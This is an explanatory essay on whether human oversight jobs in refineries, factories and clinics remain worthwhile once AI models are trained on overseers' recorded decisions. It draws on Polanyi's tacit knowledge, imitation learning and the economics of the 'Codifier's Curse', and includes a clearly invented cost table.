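# Whether human oversight roles survive once AI has learned the overseers' tacit knowledge

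## What overseers do, what they know, and what it means to capture it

In a human oversight role, an overseer is paid to monitor a machine or a model, judge its output, and correct or stop it when necessary. Examples include control-room operators in refineries, inspectors in factories, and clinicians in hospitals who review what diagnostic software proposes.

Suppose an automatic controller at a refinery is holding steam pressure near its set value by moving a valve, and every reading is within limits. The operator dislikes the way the pressure is moving, switches the controller to manual and opens the valve further than the controller would have. The pressure steadies and no alarm sounds. If a colleague asks what was wrong, the operator may say only that "it was about to drop". The plant's computer still records the time, the readings, the controller's setting and the operator's.

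One such record is of little use, but ten years of them, from every operator on every shift, give a company a large set of worked examples on which to train a model. The employer used to pay overseers for judgment it could get no other way. If a model now supplies most of that judgment, the overseers' salary buys less than it did, and they will have provided the training material themselves. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this predicament the Codifier's Curse.

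Some refineries already have parts of this in place. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) describes a pilot at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a unit that cracks heavy residual oil into lighter products. Pressure disturbances kept tripping a compressor, and operators had too little time to switch off less important equipment first. A forecasting model from Honeywell, the control-system supplier, warned operators of five pressure dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, and they used the time to shed load. Five events is a small sample, and Honeywell (2025) itself called the results preliminary. A separate tool in the same pilot uses old alarm logs and process diagrams to show operators which responses worked the last time an alarm occurred. That tool is a simple case of capture, which means recording a worker's judgment in a form that a model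 can use or learn from and that the employer or supplier controls.

### Knowing without being able to tell

The standard account of what the night-shift operator knows comes from Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist stays upright without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it while attending to something else. A blind man using a stick relies on the jerks against his palm while attending to the object at the tip. Knowledge that a person relies on in this way is tacit to the extent that they cannot say what its details are. Shifting attention to those details tends to spoil the performance, as when a batter looks at the bat and misses the ball.

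Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis worked this way. Textbooks list the symptoms, but the list is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. Percussion, in which a doctor taps the body and interprets the sound and feel, combines manual skill with trained judgment.

Observers can sometimes discover what a person knows but cannot tell, as Polanyi's own evidence shows. In an experiment he cites, Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when asked. An observer could have compiled the correct list by noting their reactions. Polanyi also grants that motion studies can identify some of the elementary acts in a skill, though he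 adds that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner must still discover how to coordinate those acts.

This is why machine learning reopened a question that older software had seemed to close. The expert systems of the 1980s needed specialists to state their rules, and *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) notes that these projects often failed because the specialists could not. Newer systems learn from demonstrations and corrections instead. The paper borrows Harry Collins's distinction between relational tacit knowledge, which people can pass on by working together (a clinician's hunch from a patient's cues), and somatic tacit knowledge, which is held in the body (a surgeon's touch). Percussion would involve both. Ganuthula and Balaraman expect models to acquire relational knowledge readily and somatic knowledge to be harder to capture. That is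 plausible, but their perspective paper does not test it.

Much of the knowledge lost when a veteran retires is not tacit. In *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, an August 2026 guest column in Water Online, Mike Karl recalls a night in 2003 at a small water utility. A level sensor had drifted, the pumps kept running, and a storage tank overflowed while an alarm showed on a screen that no one was watching. Karl, then a trainee, did not know how long the system could run with the pumps off, or what tank level would protect water pressure and the reserve for firefighting. The utility had the construction documents, but nothing that explained the operating levels.

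Those levels were undocumented, but someone who knew them could have written them down or explained them in an interview. So evidence that software can retrieve a veteran's facts and procedures doesn't show that it has learned the veteran's tacit knowledge.

### Watching, judging, intervening, answering

An oversight role bundles four functions, and automation can take them away separately.

In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth reports a field study with Mumaw, Vicente and Burns at two Canadian nuclear plants, where the researchers observed and interviewed operators during normal running. The team concluded that monitoring was closer to problem-solving than to the plain vigilance commonly assumed to be enough in quiet periods. Operators found ways to suppress meaningless changes on their displays, produce information the designers had not planned for, and make important signals stand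 out.

Judging means deciding whether what the system is doing, or proposes to do, is right. Many plants run optimising software that proposes better settings for the controllers. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes operators checking these proposals against a mental model of the plant, which lets them combine separate readings and anticipate where the process is heading.

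Intervening means acting on the judgment, usually by overriding the system, which means replacing or rejecting what it proposed. This takes physical access and authority as well as insight. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, the cooling water failed and only a worker out in the plant could repair it. Meanwhile, the person in the control room had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

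Overseers also answer for the result, which means an inquiry can question them and they can lose their licence. In the opinion column *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, Holmes (2026) argues that software should retrieve and organise information while a qualified person interprets it and remains "responsible for consequential choices". Whether having a responsible person improves the output is a separate question.

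Recorded judgment directly affects only the judging part of an overseer's job. A model trained on an operator's overrides estimates what that operator would have decided. It does not add a sensor to the plant or a motor to a hand-turned valve, and it cannot answer to an inquiry. The watching part of the job can disappear even if nobody captures what operators know. The Port Arthur forecasts took over some of the looking ahead using plant data, and did not need a record of what operators thought.

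The boundaries are not strict. Roth's operators used judgment when they chose what to watch, and logs record little of that. Amazu and colleagues point out that eye-tracking equipment is too intrusive for daily use, so a plant's ordinary records hold alarms acknowledged, procedures opened and valves moved. An operator who studies a trend for ten minutes and rightly leaves it alone may produce no entry.

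### How a model learns from people's decisions

Engineers call the basic method imitation learning. Each training example pairs a situation, such as the readings at a given moment or an X-ray image, with what a person did about it. The model outputs a decision for each situation, and a training program measures how much that decision differs from the person's choice and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The program repeats this across all the examples many times. Given a new situation, the finished model produces roughly the decision that people made in similar ones, without anyone having to state a rule.

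Suppose a log holds 2,000 occasions when steam pressure dropped and an operator opened a valve. For a typical drop, hundreds of similar records show how far to open it. If the pressure one day falls three times faster than in any of the records, a model trained on the log will still output a valve setting, but its training never tested it on such a case. Two models could match all 2,000 records equally well and still output very different settings here.

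Missing inputs cause a different problem. An operator may open a valve early because a colleague has phoned about maintenance next door. If the log omits the call, it shows different decisions in two nearly identical situations, and the trained model's output falls somewhere in between. The Port Arthur team's forecasts had a related limit. Control Global lists severe weather, equipment failures in connected units and ongoing maintenance among the factors the team wanted to add. An operator can learn about all of these at a shift handover.

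Skilled people also keep their plants out of trouble, so there are few examples of trouble to learn from. A model trained on their work can make small errors that lead to conditions they rarely let develop. The usual remedy is to let the model act and have an expert correct it, so that the training data includes the situations the model will meet in use. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes several versions. In one, the expert's control shrinks as the model improves. In another, the system calls on the expert only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. An overseer who corrects a working system does much the same job as these experts, whether or not anyone planned it as training.

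In *I3L* (2026), three people remotely supervised a robot learning to hang up a mug, taking control when it went wrong. Each person collected 25 attempts in each of three rounds, and the robot's model learned from the corrections. The share of control that the humans had to take, pooled over all rounds so far, fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. This is only one task and 225 attempts, and mistakes with a mug matter far less than mistakes in a reactor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures increase. Any such drop could mean that people have stopped stepping in when they should.

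### Three settings

In factories, the overseers who matter most here are inspectors, who accept or reject parts, and machine setters, who adjust equipment when the material, the tool or the product changes. Holmes cites a 2025 Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large companies with US operations, in which 29% reported using AI or machine learning at the facility or network level. Holmes imagines an operator trying to trace a recurring fault. Software could gather the approved instructions and earlier maintenance notes, but the operator would still have to check whether they fit the machine's present condition.

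Operators of continuous process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and power stations, have no finished item to inspect. *The Acquisition of Knowledge and Skills for Taskwork and Teamwork* (Kluge, 2014) describes control in these industries as minimising unwanted variation in a process that has its own dynamics and changes if left alone. Operators are therefore also making a decision when they do nothing.

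Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician an alert, a risk score, or a suggested diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians' knowledge is often captured during their ordinary work. They label the images used to train diagnostic models, and in Ganuthula and Balaraman's example of screening for diabetic eye disease, their overrides help refine the algorithm on unusual cases.

The settings differ in how easily anyone can find out whether the overseer was right. A factory can measure a rejected part again the next morning. A biopsy or the passage of time settles some diagnoses. The night-shift operator's correction is the hardest to check, because the pressure held and nobody will ever know whether it would have dropped without the correction.

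### When a role is vestigial

A role is vestigial if removing it would leave results no worse, whether or not someone still fills it. Testing for this means comparing outcomes with and without the overseer. How busy the overseer looks is weak evidence, because a clinician may approve hundreds of correct recommendations a day without changing any outcome, while an operator who intervenes only twice a year may be preventing two shutdowns.

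The definition also leaves out money. An employer can rationally cut a role that does some good, if the good is worth less than the salary, and can rationally keep a vestigial one because a regulator demands it or because someone has to take the blame. What becomes of a role is thus a separate matter from whether it was useful, and there are four possible fates:

- The employer removes the role, and the system runs without an overseer.
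- The employer spreads it, so that one person covers more machines or patients than before.
- The employer keeps it, and the overseer still improves results.
- The employer keeps it, and the overseer no longer does. The role is vestigial but filled.

Staffing debates most easily overlook spreading, where each operator covers more units, because the job title survives. If each operator takes on two units instead of one, half the posts disappear. Suppliers already advertise something similar. Honeywell (2026) introduced a control-room platform, demonstrated at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, that is meant to act on the operator's behalf when something goes wrong. The company says it widens each operator's responsibilities and lets less experienced staff run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. These are a seller's claims, and the announcement gives no staffing figures.

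The two ways of keeping a role are hard to tell apart from outside. In both, the same person sits at the same screen and signs the same log, and if the system is good, weeks may pass without an override. Distinguishing them requires a trial that runs the system with and without the overseer, or a close look at the few occasions when the overseer and the system disagreed.

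## The argument that captured judgment makes overseers uneconomic

An overseer who improves results today can still stop being worth the salary. According to the argument about captured judgment, this happens because the overseer's own work produces the records that train a replacement. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Employers pay overseers for judgment that the machine lacks.
2. Employers can record that judgment.
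3. Workers will let them record it.
4. A model trained on the records matches the overseers.
5. Employers then cut the post.
6. The overseers' skill then disappears, which makes the cut hard to reverse.

The prediction that oversight posts will disappear depends on premises 1 to 5. Premise 6, if true, makes cutting them riskier, because an employer that could rehire competent overseers within a month would risk little by trying to do without them.

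### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 is false wherever the employer is paying for something other than judgment, such as physical work in the plant or someone to be accountable for the result.

Whether employers can record the judgment (premise 2) depends on how much of it leaves a trace, and employers are collecting more traces. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that factory workers in India have been asked to wear GoPro cameras on the job, with the eventual aim of training robots to take over. A camera records hand movements that a machine's log omits, but not what the hands feel. The premise would fail if skilled people kept correctly making different decisions in cases that look identical in the best possible record.

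Premise 3 would fail if workers withheld what they know or won enforceable limits on its use. But The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Those professionals chose the work, so their willingness is weak evidence about employees whose own employer records them.

In premise 4, "matches" could mean that the model agrees with the overseers on nearly all decisions, or that adding an overseer would improve little on the model alone. Suppose a model agrees with the overseers on 99.9% of 100,000 decisions. The other 100 may be trivial, or they may include every case that justified employing the overseers. If a trial showed that the model with an overseer clearly outperformed the model alone, that would refute the premise, however high the agreement. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson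 and Hitzig (2025) concede that models can fail on rare cases, which is where the dangerous errors occur in medicine. They expect the human advantage to shrink as systems collect more rare cases and learn from fewer examples.

Premise 5 is about employers, and it could fail even if the model were perfect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to licensing rules for pilots, physicians and engineers, and to people's wish for a human in charge of decisions that matter to them. It would count against the premise if employers kept filling the post even though they had a model that matched the overseer's judgment and no legal duty to keep a human.

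Their history of retailing also includes a halfway case, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields. In the 1980s, a system at its headquarters told each store when to mix dough, when to bake and whether to call in extra staff. Store managers no longer made those decisions, but the stores still had managers.

Premise 6 fails if people can relearn the work quickly, or if the employer never needs them again. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, consider a hypothetical company whose staff lose 10% of their checking ability each period. If new training takes four periods to have any effect, staff who start exactly at the required level fall to 73% of it before the training works. To meet the requirement throughout, the company would have to start with 37% more ability than it needs. A company that can safely halt the process in the meantime needs little or no extra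 ability.

### Moving the decision to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give a reason why local staff would lose their authority once their knowledge is captured. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs, much of it tacit, is scattered among people on the spot.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, each running a business such as a café. A café is valuable only to people who also have the local knowledge. No contract can cover every contingency, so each party decides how much effort to put in based on the share of the proceeds it could later claim. As long as the knowledge stays in the manager's head, taking the café away gives the manager less reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes and doesn't strengthen headquarters' own incentives, so control should stay local.

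If AI turns that knowledge into something headquarters can own, the café and the knowledge can move together, and the gains from coordination come into play. In the model, central control is certain to do better when

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ (lambda) is the factor by which running the sites jointly multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α (alpha) is the fraction of the return from working with headquarters that the manager could obtain alone. A manager who could obtain a tenth alone should lose control if running the sites jointly raises the return on extra effort by more than 30%. For a manager who could obtain half, the threshold is 150%.

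A refinery operator can produce almost nothing with one unit alone, and the units feed one another, so α is low and λ is probably high. This makes process plants strong candidates for central control. But a remote operations centre staffed by people is also central control. The theory explains why authority might move away from the on-site operator, but it has no term for whether anyone checks the result.

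### Two cost curves and the gap between them

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives checking its own cost. The paper numbers all the tasks in an economy, uses i for any one of them, and assigns each task two costs.

The cost to automate task i is

c_A(i) = H(i) / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

- H(i) is how complicated the task is, in the sense of how many things someone would have to measure to get it right.
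- K_C is the available computing power.
- A is public knowledge, such as published research and openly available models.
- K_IP is proprietary knowledge, which includes a company's own logs of unusual cases.

More computing power or more knowledge of either sort makes the task cheaper to automate. The cost to verify, meaning the cost of having a person check the output, behaves differently:

c_H(i) = wage × t_fb(i) / S_nm

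- The wage is what the checker earns, and it rises with experience.
- t_fb(i) is the feedback delay, the time before reality shows whether the output was right.
- S_nm is the checker's stock of experience with work that nobody has managed to measure.

The delay counts as a cost because somebody remains responsible for any undiscovered error in the meantime. Experience lowers that cost because veterans can often predict the outcome. By this formula, checking a factory part is cheap, but checking the refinery operator's early correction is almost unaffordable because no outcome will ever confirm it.

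Each cost has a threshold. A company automates a task when c_A is below the wage, and has a person check it when c_H is below B, the most it will pay for verification. Catalini and colleagues write m_A for the share of tasks that pass the automation test and m_H for the share that pass the checking test. The measurability gap is the difference:

Δm = m_A − m_H

Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which 70 are cheap to automate and 50 are affordable to check. The gap is 20 percentage points, but this can understate the problem because the tasks that are affordable to check may not be the ones that machines take over. If only 40 tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, machines can cheaply do another 30 that nobody can afford to check. The paper calls those 30 the Runaway Risk Zone and the 40 the Safe Industrial Zone. People still do the remaining 30 tasks, of which ten are affordable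 to check and 20 are not.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. Computing power can grow without any obvious limit, so m_A rises towards 100%, while m_H depends on human experience, which takes years to build and may shrink once machines do the routine work that trained people (the Missing Junior Loop). They also recognise that better monitoring tools would shorten the feedback delay and simulator practice would add to experience, both of which would counteract the widening. The net effect depends on quantities that the model does not specify, and its equations are stylised and not based on plant or hospital data.

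### The Codifier's Curse

Captured judgment enters the model through K_IP. Catalini and colleagues add a term for what they call tacit extraction, the knowledge that a company gains as a by-product of having people check its machines:

new knowledge from checking = β × T_nm

T_nm is the time people spend on work that nobody can yet measure, mainly steering and checking machines. The capture rate β is how efficiently the company's systems turn that time into usable records. Every correction or approval adds to K_IP, which lowers the cost of automation. Under this effect, called the Codifier's Curse, people who check today's system to keep it safe also make themselves easier to replace.

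An operator is valuable for handling cases that are new to the model. Once the operator has dealt with a strange pressure pattern and the response has been logged, that pattern is no longer new. The operator therefore keeps this advantage only if new kinds of trouble arise at the plant faster than old ones are recorded. Ageing equipment and changes in feedstock both cause new kinds of trouble, so the advantage need not disappear.

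Under the cost formula, the curse is also stronger where more of the relevant knowledge is local. Suppose public knowledge counts for 60 units and a company's own records for 40. Doubling the records raises the total from 100 to 140 and cuts the cost to automate by 29%. If public knowledge counts for 960 units instead, the same doubling cuts the cost by only about 4%. Refusing to be recorded would therefore protect workers' jobs only where public knowledge was not enough to automate them.

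The extraction term is crude because it multiplies hours by a constant, so an hour of approving routine decisions adds as much as an hour spent on a once-a-decade emergency, and a novice's hour adds as much as a veteran's. Records that hold thousands of near-identical approvals are unlikely to be worth as much as this implies. Catalini and colleagues treat the curse as an extension of their core model, so they describe the mechanism but don't derive how fast it runs.

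K_IP lowers the cost of doing a task, but an overseer's job is to check it. The paper connects cheaper automation to fewer overseers by classifying any check that becomes measurable as execution, which machines can compete to do. A software test that passes or fails automatically is one example, and an inspector who compares a part with a written tolerance is doing similar work. Wu's (2026) slides for a California town hall, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, divide tasks by whether they are measurable, whereas older accounts divide them by whether they are routine. Under Wu's division, years of training protect an overseer only if the work is hard to measure.

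### The rival conclusion: checkers become scarce

The same model supports nearly the opposite forecast. Catalini and colleagues say explicitly that it does not predict an end to hiring experts. If machines produce far more output and people must still check it, people who can do the checking become the scarce input.

This follows because the paper multiplies measurable work by human steering instead of adding the two, so more of one makes an extra unit of the other more productive. If the two carry equal weight, quadrupling the machine work doubles the effective labour that one more hour of human checking contributes. The paper assumes this multiplication and defends it as a simple way to represent two inputs that need each other. If machine output turned out to need little checking, the boost would disappear.

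For now, most deployed AI agents seem to get human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up paying for about a third more checking. Both findings concern software agents, and heavy use of human reviewers shows that companies want checking but doesn't show that the checking works.

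Checking may also stay expensive for a reason only implicit in the cost formula. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that reviewers can find an error in a general-purpose system's analysis only if they already know the right analysis or work it out independently. Careful review then uses up the time that automation was supposed to save. The paper considers oversight workable for narrow tools, where the person adds context that the tool lacks. Most systems in factories, process plants and hospitals have so far been narrow, so this argument that checkers will be scarce is stronger for office work than for the shop floor.

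Scarcity does not guarantee many jobs, either. Suppose an expert with four times the experience earns eight times the wage. By the cost formula, each check then costs twice as much, and some employers will run the system unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to hire experts where failure is expensive for the company itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence. They also expect checkers to sample the output, because nobody can read all of it. An overseer may then be better paid but cover ten times as many decisions, so the same number of decisions would employ far fewer overseers.

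A long feedback delay protects the overseer's knowledge by giving a model fewer clear verdicts to learn from, but it also makes the overseer's checking more expensive. The paper emphasizes the protection in its advice to workers and the expense in its cost formula. Both effects apply to a control-room operator at once.

So the two forecasts can hold for different people in the same workplace. Catalini and colleagues expect specialist validators, whose verdicts double as training labels, to be among the first replaced, and people who detect unusual risks and accept liability for them to be scarce. The two groups differ in whether anyone can turn the check itself into a measurement. However, this makes the scarcity forecast hard to refute, because any check that a machine learns to do stops counting as human checking under the paper's definitions, and whatever remains will always look like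 something only people can do. Estimating how much remains, and what it is worth to an employer, requires other evidence.

### What an overseer is worth: an illustrative calculation

An employer deciding about one post can set the errors the overseer catches against the trouble the overseer causes and the cost of staffing:

Net value = n·e·d·L − n(1−e)·f·c − w

- n is the number of decisions the system makes in a year.
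- e is the share of them that are wrong.
- d is the share of wrong decisions that the overseers catch and put right.
- L is the loss from each error that gets through.
- f is the share of correct decisions that the overseers wrongly overturn.
- c is the cost of each wrong override.
- w is the yearly cost of staffing the post.

The figures in the table are invented. In every column the system makes 100,000 decisions a year, the overseers wrongly overturn 0.5% of the correct ones at a cost of $100 each, and staffing costs $400,000. Before capture, the system is wrong 2% of the time and the overseers catch 60% of its errors. After capture, a better model is wrong 0.5% of the time. The overseers then catch only 40% of its errors, assuming that a model trained on their decisions tends to make the same mistakes they would.

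| | Before capture, $500 per error | After capture, $500 per error | After capture, $5,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |
| Loss avoided | $600,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of wrong overrides | $49,000 | $49,750 | $49,750 |
| Staffing | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| **Net value** | **+$151,000** | **−$349,750** | **+$550,250** |

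Once the model has captured the overseer's judgment, a profitable oversight post runs at a heavy loss. If each error then costs ten times as much, the post becomes more profitable than it was before capture. Its value depends on what the remaining errors cost and how many of them a person catches, not on the model's accuracy alone.

Before the AI captures the overseers' judgment, the post pays for itself if an error costs more than about $374. Afterwards, that threshold rises to about $2,249. If each error then costs $500, even overseers who caught every one would save only $250,000, which is less than the post costs, so no amount of skill or training would make it pay for itself. If each error costs $5,000, overseers need to catch only 18% of them to cover the cost of the post.

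Before salaries, the loss-making post in the middle column still improves results by $50,250 a year, so it is not vestigial. It would become vestigial if the overseers caught fewer than about 20% of the errors, because their wrong overrides would then cost more than their good ones saved.

Whether errors get more expensive as they get rarer is an empirical question. They would if better models removed the common, cheap mistakes first and left the strange ones. The formula also uses the average cost of an error, which can be misleading. Suppose that 499 of the 500 remaining errors cost $500 each and one costs $2 million. The average is then about $4,500, which seems to justify the post comfortably. But if the overseers catch 40% of the cheap errors and miss the expensive one, the post loses the employer about $350,000 that year. If they also catch the expensive one, the post is worth $1.65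 million. An employer therefore needs to know what share of the total loss its overseers prevent, which it can't work out from the number of errors they catch.

Overseers' own reports are a poor guide to how many errors they catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that raised no alarm. The catch rate also depends on how readily people intervene. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, checkers working without their automated aid found 50.0% of errors when they accepted a 5% false-alarm rate, and 78.9% when they accepted 20%. In the invented example, doubling the rate of wrong overrides costs another $49,750. A rise of two percentage points in the catch rate justifies that expense if each error costs $5,000, but the rise would have to be 20 points if each error costs $500.

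Nor does an employer have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for single items, in which review pays when

probability the item is right < 1 − error probability left after review − (cost of review / loss per error)

Checking costs $4 per decision in the example. If wrong overrides are ignored, the rule supports review in the first and third columns of the table but not in the second, which matches the table's results. The rule applies to each decision separately, so an employer can use it for doubtful cases alone. If the software flagged 10% of decisions, a team a tenth the size could check only those, and nine-tenths of the posts would be lost. At $500 per error, the smaller team would be worth about $5,000 a year if the flagged decisions included half of all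 errors, and about $55,000 if they included every error.

All of this assumes that the employer knows the new error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of AI models reviewing AI output, gives a rule of thumb for declaring review unnecessary: the number of decisions that must be checked without finding a mistake is three divided by the highest error rate at which skipping review would be acceptable. If each error costs $500, the overseer's post stops paying for itself once the error rate falls below about 2.2%, so about 134 checks without a mistake would be enough. If each error costs $5,000, the threshold is about 0.22%, and the employer needs more than 1,300. A model that was wrong 0.5% of the time would probably make six or seven mistakes in that many decisions, and would rightly fail. Somebody also has to mark the decisions right or wrong, and where outcomes are slow to appear,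 the people best able to do that are the overseers whose posts are in question.

The formula covers one year and leaves out what the employer loses if it needs those people again. *When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes scoring that loss before cutting a role. Its score for eroded tacit knowledge gives 40% of the weight to how hard the role is to codify, 30% to how irreversible the loss would be and 30% to how critical the role is. A second score covers lost resilience, including whether people could run the operation by hand and how many automated systems depend on one another. Neither score is in dollars, so an employer would still have to estimate what the losses are worth. In the middle column of the table, being able to call on the overseers again would have to be worth $349,750 a year to justify keeping them all.

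## How judgment is recorded and how much of it a model learns

For decades engineers have tried to put specialists' judgment into machines, and their methods have come to require less explanation from the specialist. Interviewing requires an expert who can state rules, while data logging only requires one who does the job. This difference is relevant to two premises of the argument against overseers, namely that employers can record overseers' judgment and that a model trained on the records will match them.

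### Interviews turned into rules

In 1985 Aldo Cimino, a specialist in the cookers that sterilise canned food, was about to retire from the Campbell Soup Company after 44 years. Oravec writes in *Canning Knowledge* that the company reportedly intended to replace him with a new expert system rather than train apprentices.

Accounts differ on what the system did. Oravec describes it as gauging how long to cook the products. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, a collection of exhibition material from the period, describes a program for diagnosing faults in the cookers and includes one of its rules. Under that rule, a cooling spray's valve is not working properly if the temperature is off, the trouble is at that spray, the air signals into and out of the spray's controller are correct, and the valve is not open. The program reasoned backwards, starting from a possible conclusion such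 as "the valve is faulty", finding the rules that would establish it, and checking their conditions.

A junior technician could check those conditions too. But the builders drew the rules from conversation, so the system could hold only what the experts managed to say. If Cimino sometimes suspected a valve because the cooker sounded wrong, no rule would reflect that unless he noticed this and mentioned it. *Expert Systems and Knowledge-Based Engineering (1984-1991)* (Oravec, 2014) reports that Campbell did use the system in food production. Engineers similarly built controllers for cement kilns from operators' stated rules.

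Software can threaten oversight jobs using only stated rules. The museum's material also covers NAVEX, a NASA expert system for the console that tracked the space shuttle's navigation during its return to Earth. Three operators had been checking more than 100 radar parameters and up to 50 status lights. With NAVEX, one operator could supposedly do the work faster and more accurately than the three. This claim comes from an exhibition label, not a trial, but if it is right, NAVEX made two of the three jobs unnecessary without capturing anyone's tacit knowledge.

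### Copying what people do

Behavioural cloning, an early form of imitation learning, trains a program on records of an expert's actions, without interviewing the expert. *Behavioural Cloning*, from the University of New South Wales, describes a version in which the learning program outputs a set of rules. Record-playback machine tools had repeated a machinist's movements decades earlier, but a clone's output depends on the situation, so it can respond to disturbances that a fixed recording can't.

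By the mid-1990s researchers had trained programs to copy how people balanced a pole on a moving cart, flew simulated aircraft and controlled cranes. Some of the programs performed better than the people they copied. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, called this the clean-up effect. He and his colleagues first noticed it in pole balancing, and it appeared again in autopilots for a simulated F-16 fighter, which controlled the aircraft more tightly than the human pilot had.

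The usual explanation for how a model can outperform the people it learned from is that it averages out their inconsistency. Suppose an operator ought to open a valve to 40% but typically misses by about 3 percentage points in either direction. Averaging n similar records shrinks the typical miss to 3/√n, so with 100 records it falls to 0.3 points. However, if the operator always opens the valve 5 points too far, the average is also 5 points too far, and more records won't correct it. A model can therefore do better than its overseers on routine work and still repeat their consistent errors.

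Sammut (2001) describes the early clones as brittle and difficult to understand. Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, also report brittle controllers when a program learns directly which action goes with which state. They split the problem in two, so that one program learns the path along which the operator steers the system and another learns how the system responds to the controls.

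This might help in controlling a crane, for example. A direct clone may contain a rule to move the lever left by a certain amount at a certain angle of swing. If the next load is twice as heavy, the same movement has a different effect and the rule fails. With the split, the desired path of the load can stay the same while the software uses an updated model of the crane to work out a new lever movement. Suc and Bratko found that this approach usually worked better than direct cloning.

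The split also shows that only a small part of the learning may depend on the overseer. Anyone can use equipment data to learn how a crane or a distillation column responds, no matter who is at the controls. The operator's records add information about where a skilled person wants the process to go.

### Corrections and overrides as labels

Once a system is running, its overseers produce a more targeted kind of record. An override contains both what the system proposed and what the person did instead. Engineers call this a preference pair. A common way to train on such pairs gives each answer a score and treats the probability that the expert prefers the corrected one as

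P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ is the score of the correction and s₂ the score of the rejected proposal. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. Training adjusts the model to widen the gap, and at a gap of 2 points P is about 88%. The pair teaches the model which answer was better in that situation, but it doesn't contain the reason.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose building a whole working relationship on these pairs. At first, the system only stores an expert's corrections and looks them up when a similar request arrives. The corrections take effect within hours, leave the underlying model unchanged and are fully reversible. Once there are enough of them, the organisation can use them to retrain the model. A comparison that the software makes between its own drafts counts 0.2 to 0.5 times as much as a human correction.

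The same records determine how much freedom the system gets. For each skill, it moves from drafting under full review to acting alone if people are correcting it less often than before, the correction rate is below a set limit, and a person authorises the change. This builds the Codifier's Curse into the design, because the overseer's falling workload is the trigger for reducing oversight.

A low correction rate may only reflect careless reviewing, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors. Suppose reviewers correct 5% of outputs but catch only half of the planted errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and nobody corrects good output, the real error rate is about 10%. Without such a check, the training data is also unreliable, because every error a tired reviewer approves is logged as a good answer.

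The evidence that the scheme captures judgment is thin. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. After a structured process turned one professional's materials into explicit guidance, the average quality score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1. But another AI model gave those scores, before the professional had checked the answers. A high score means that the output fitted a written rubric, which covers only the part of the professional's approach that someone had already put into words.

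### Training on expert judgments

A better test would compare a model's performance when given the experts' written instructions with its performance after training on their decisions. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, comes close. Bridgewater is an investment firm whose analysts sift through many news stories, research reports and emails. They can easily tell whether an article matters but find it hard to say how they know. For example, they judged an article about Donald Trump's designs on Greenland irrelevant and one about new tariffs on China highly relevant, although both mix geopolitics with finance.

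The firm tested general-purpose models on six such tasks, counting an answer as correct if it agreed with the investors. With a prompt that only stated the task, the models averaged about 50%. With instructions written by the experts, they reached the mid-70s, and the best got 78.2%. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work. Bridgewater then trained an openly available model on labelled examples and reached 84.7%, at less than a thirteenth of the running cost per task.

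By Bridgewater's own account, written instructions produced about 25 of the 35 points in the rise from 50% to 85%. Training on examples added roughly the last ten, or 6.5 if the comparison is with the best prompted model. Those last points still matter, because they carried the system past the investors' threshold and removed 30% of the remaining errors. But the experts could explain most of what the general models lacked when asked. Press coverage has nonetheless treated the rise as a measure of tacit knowledge. In The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor writes that better prompts did not work.

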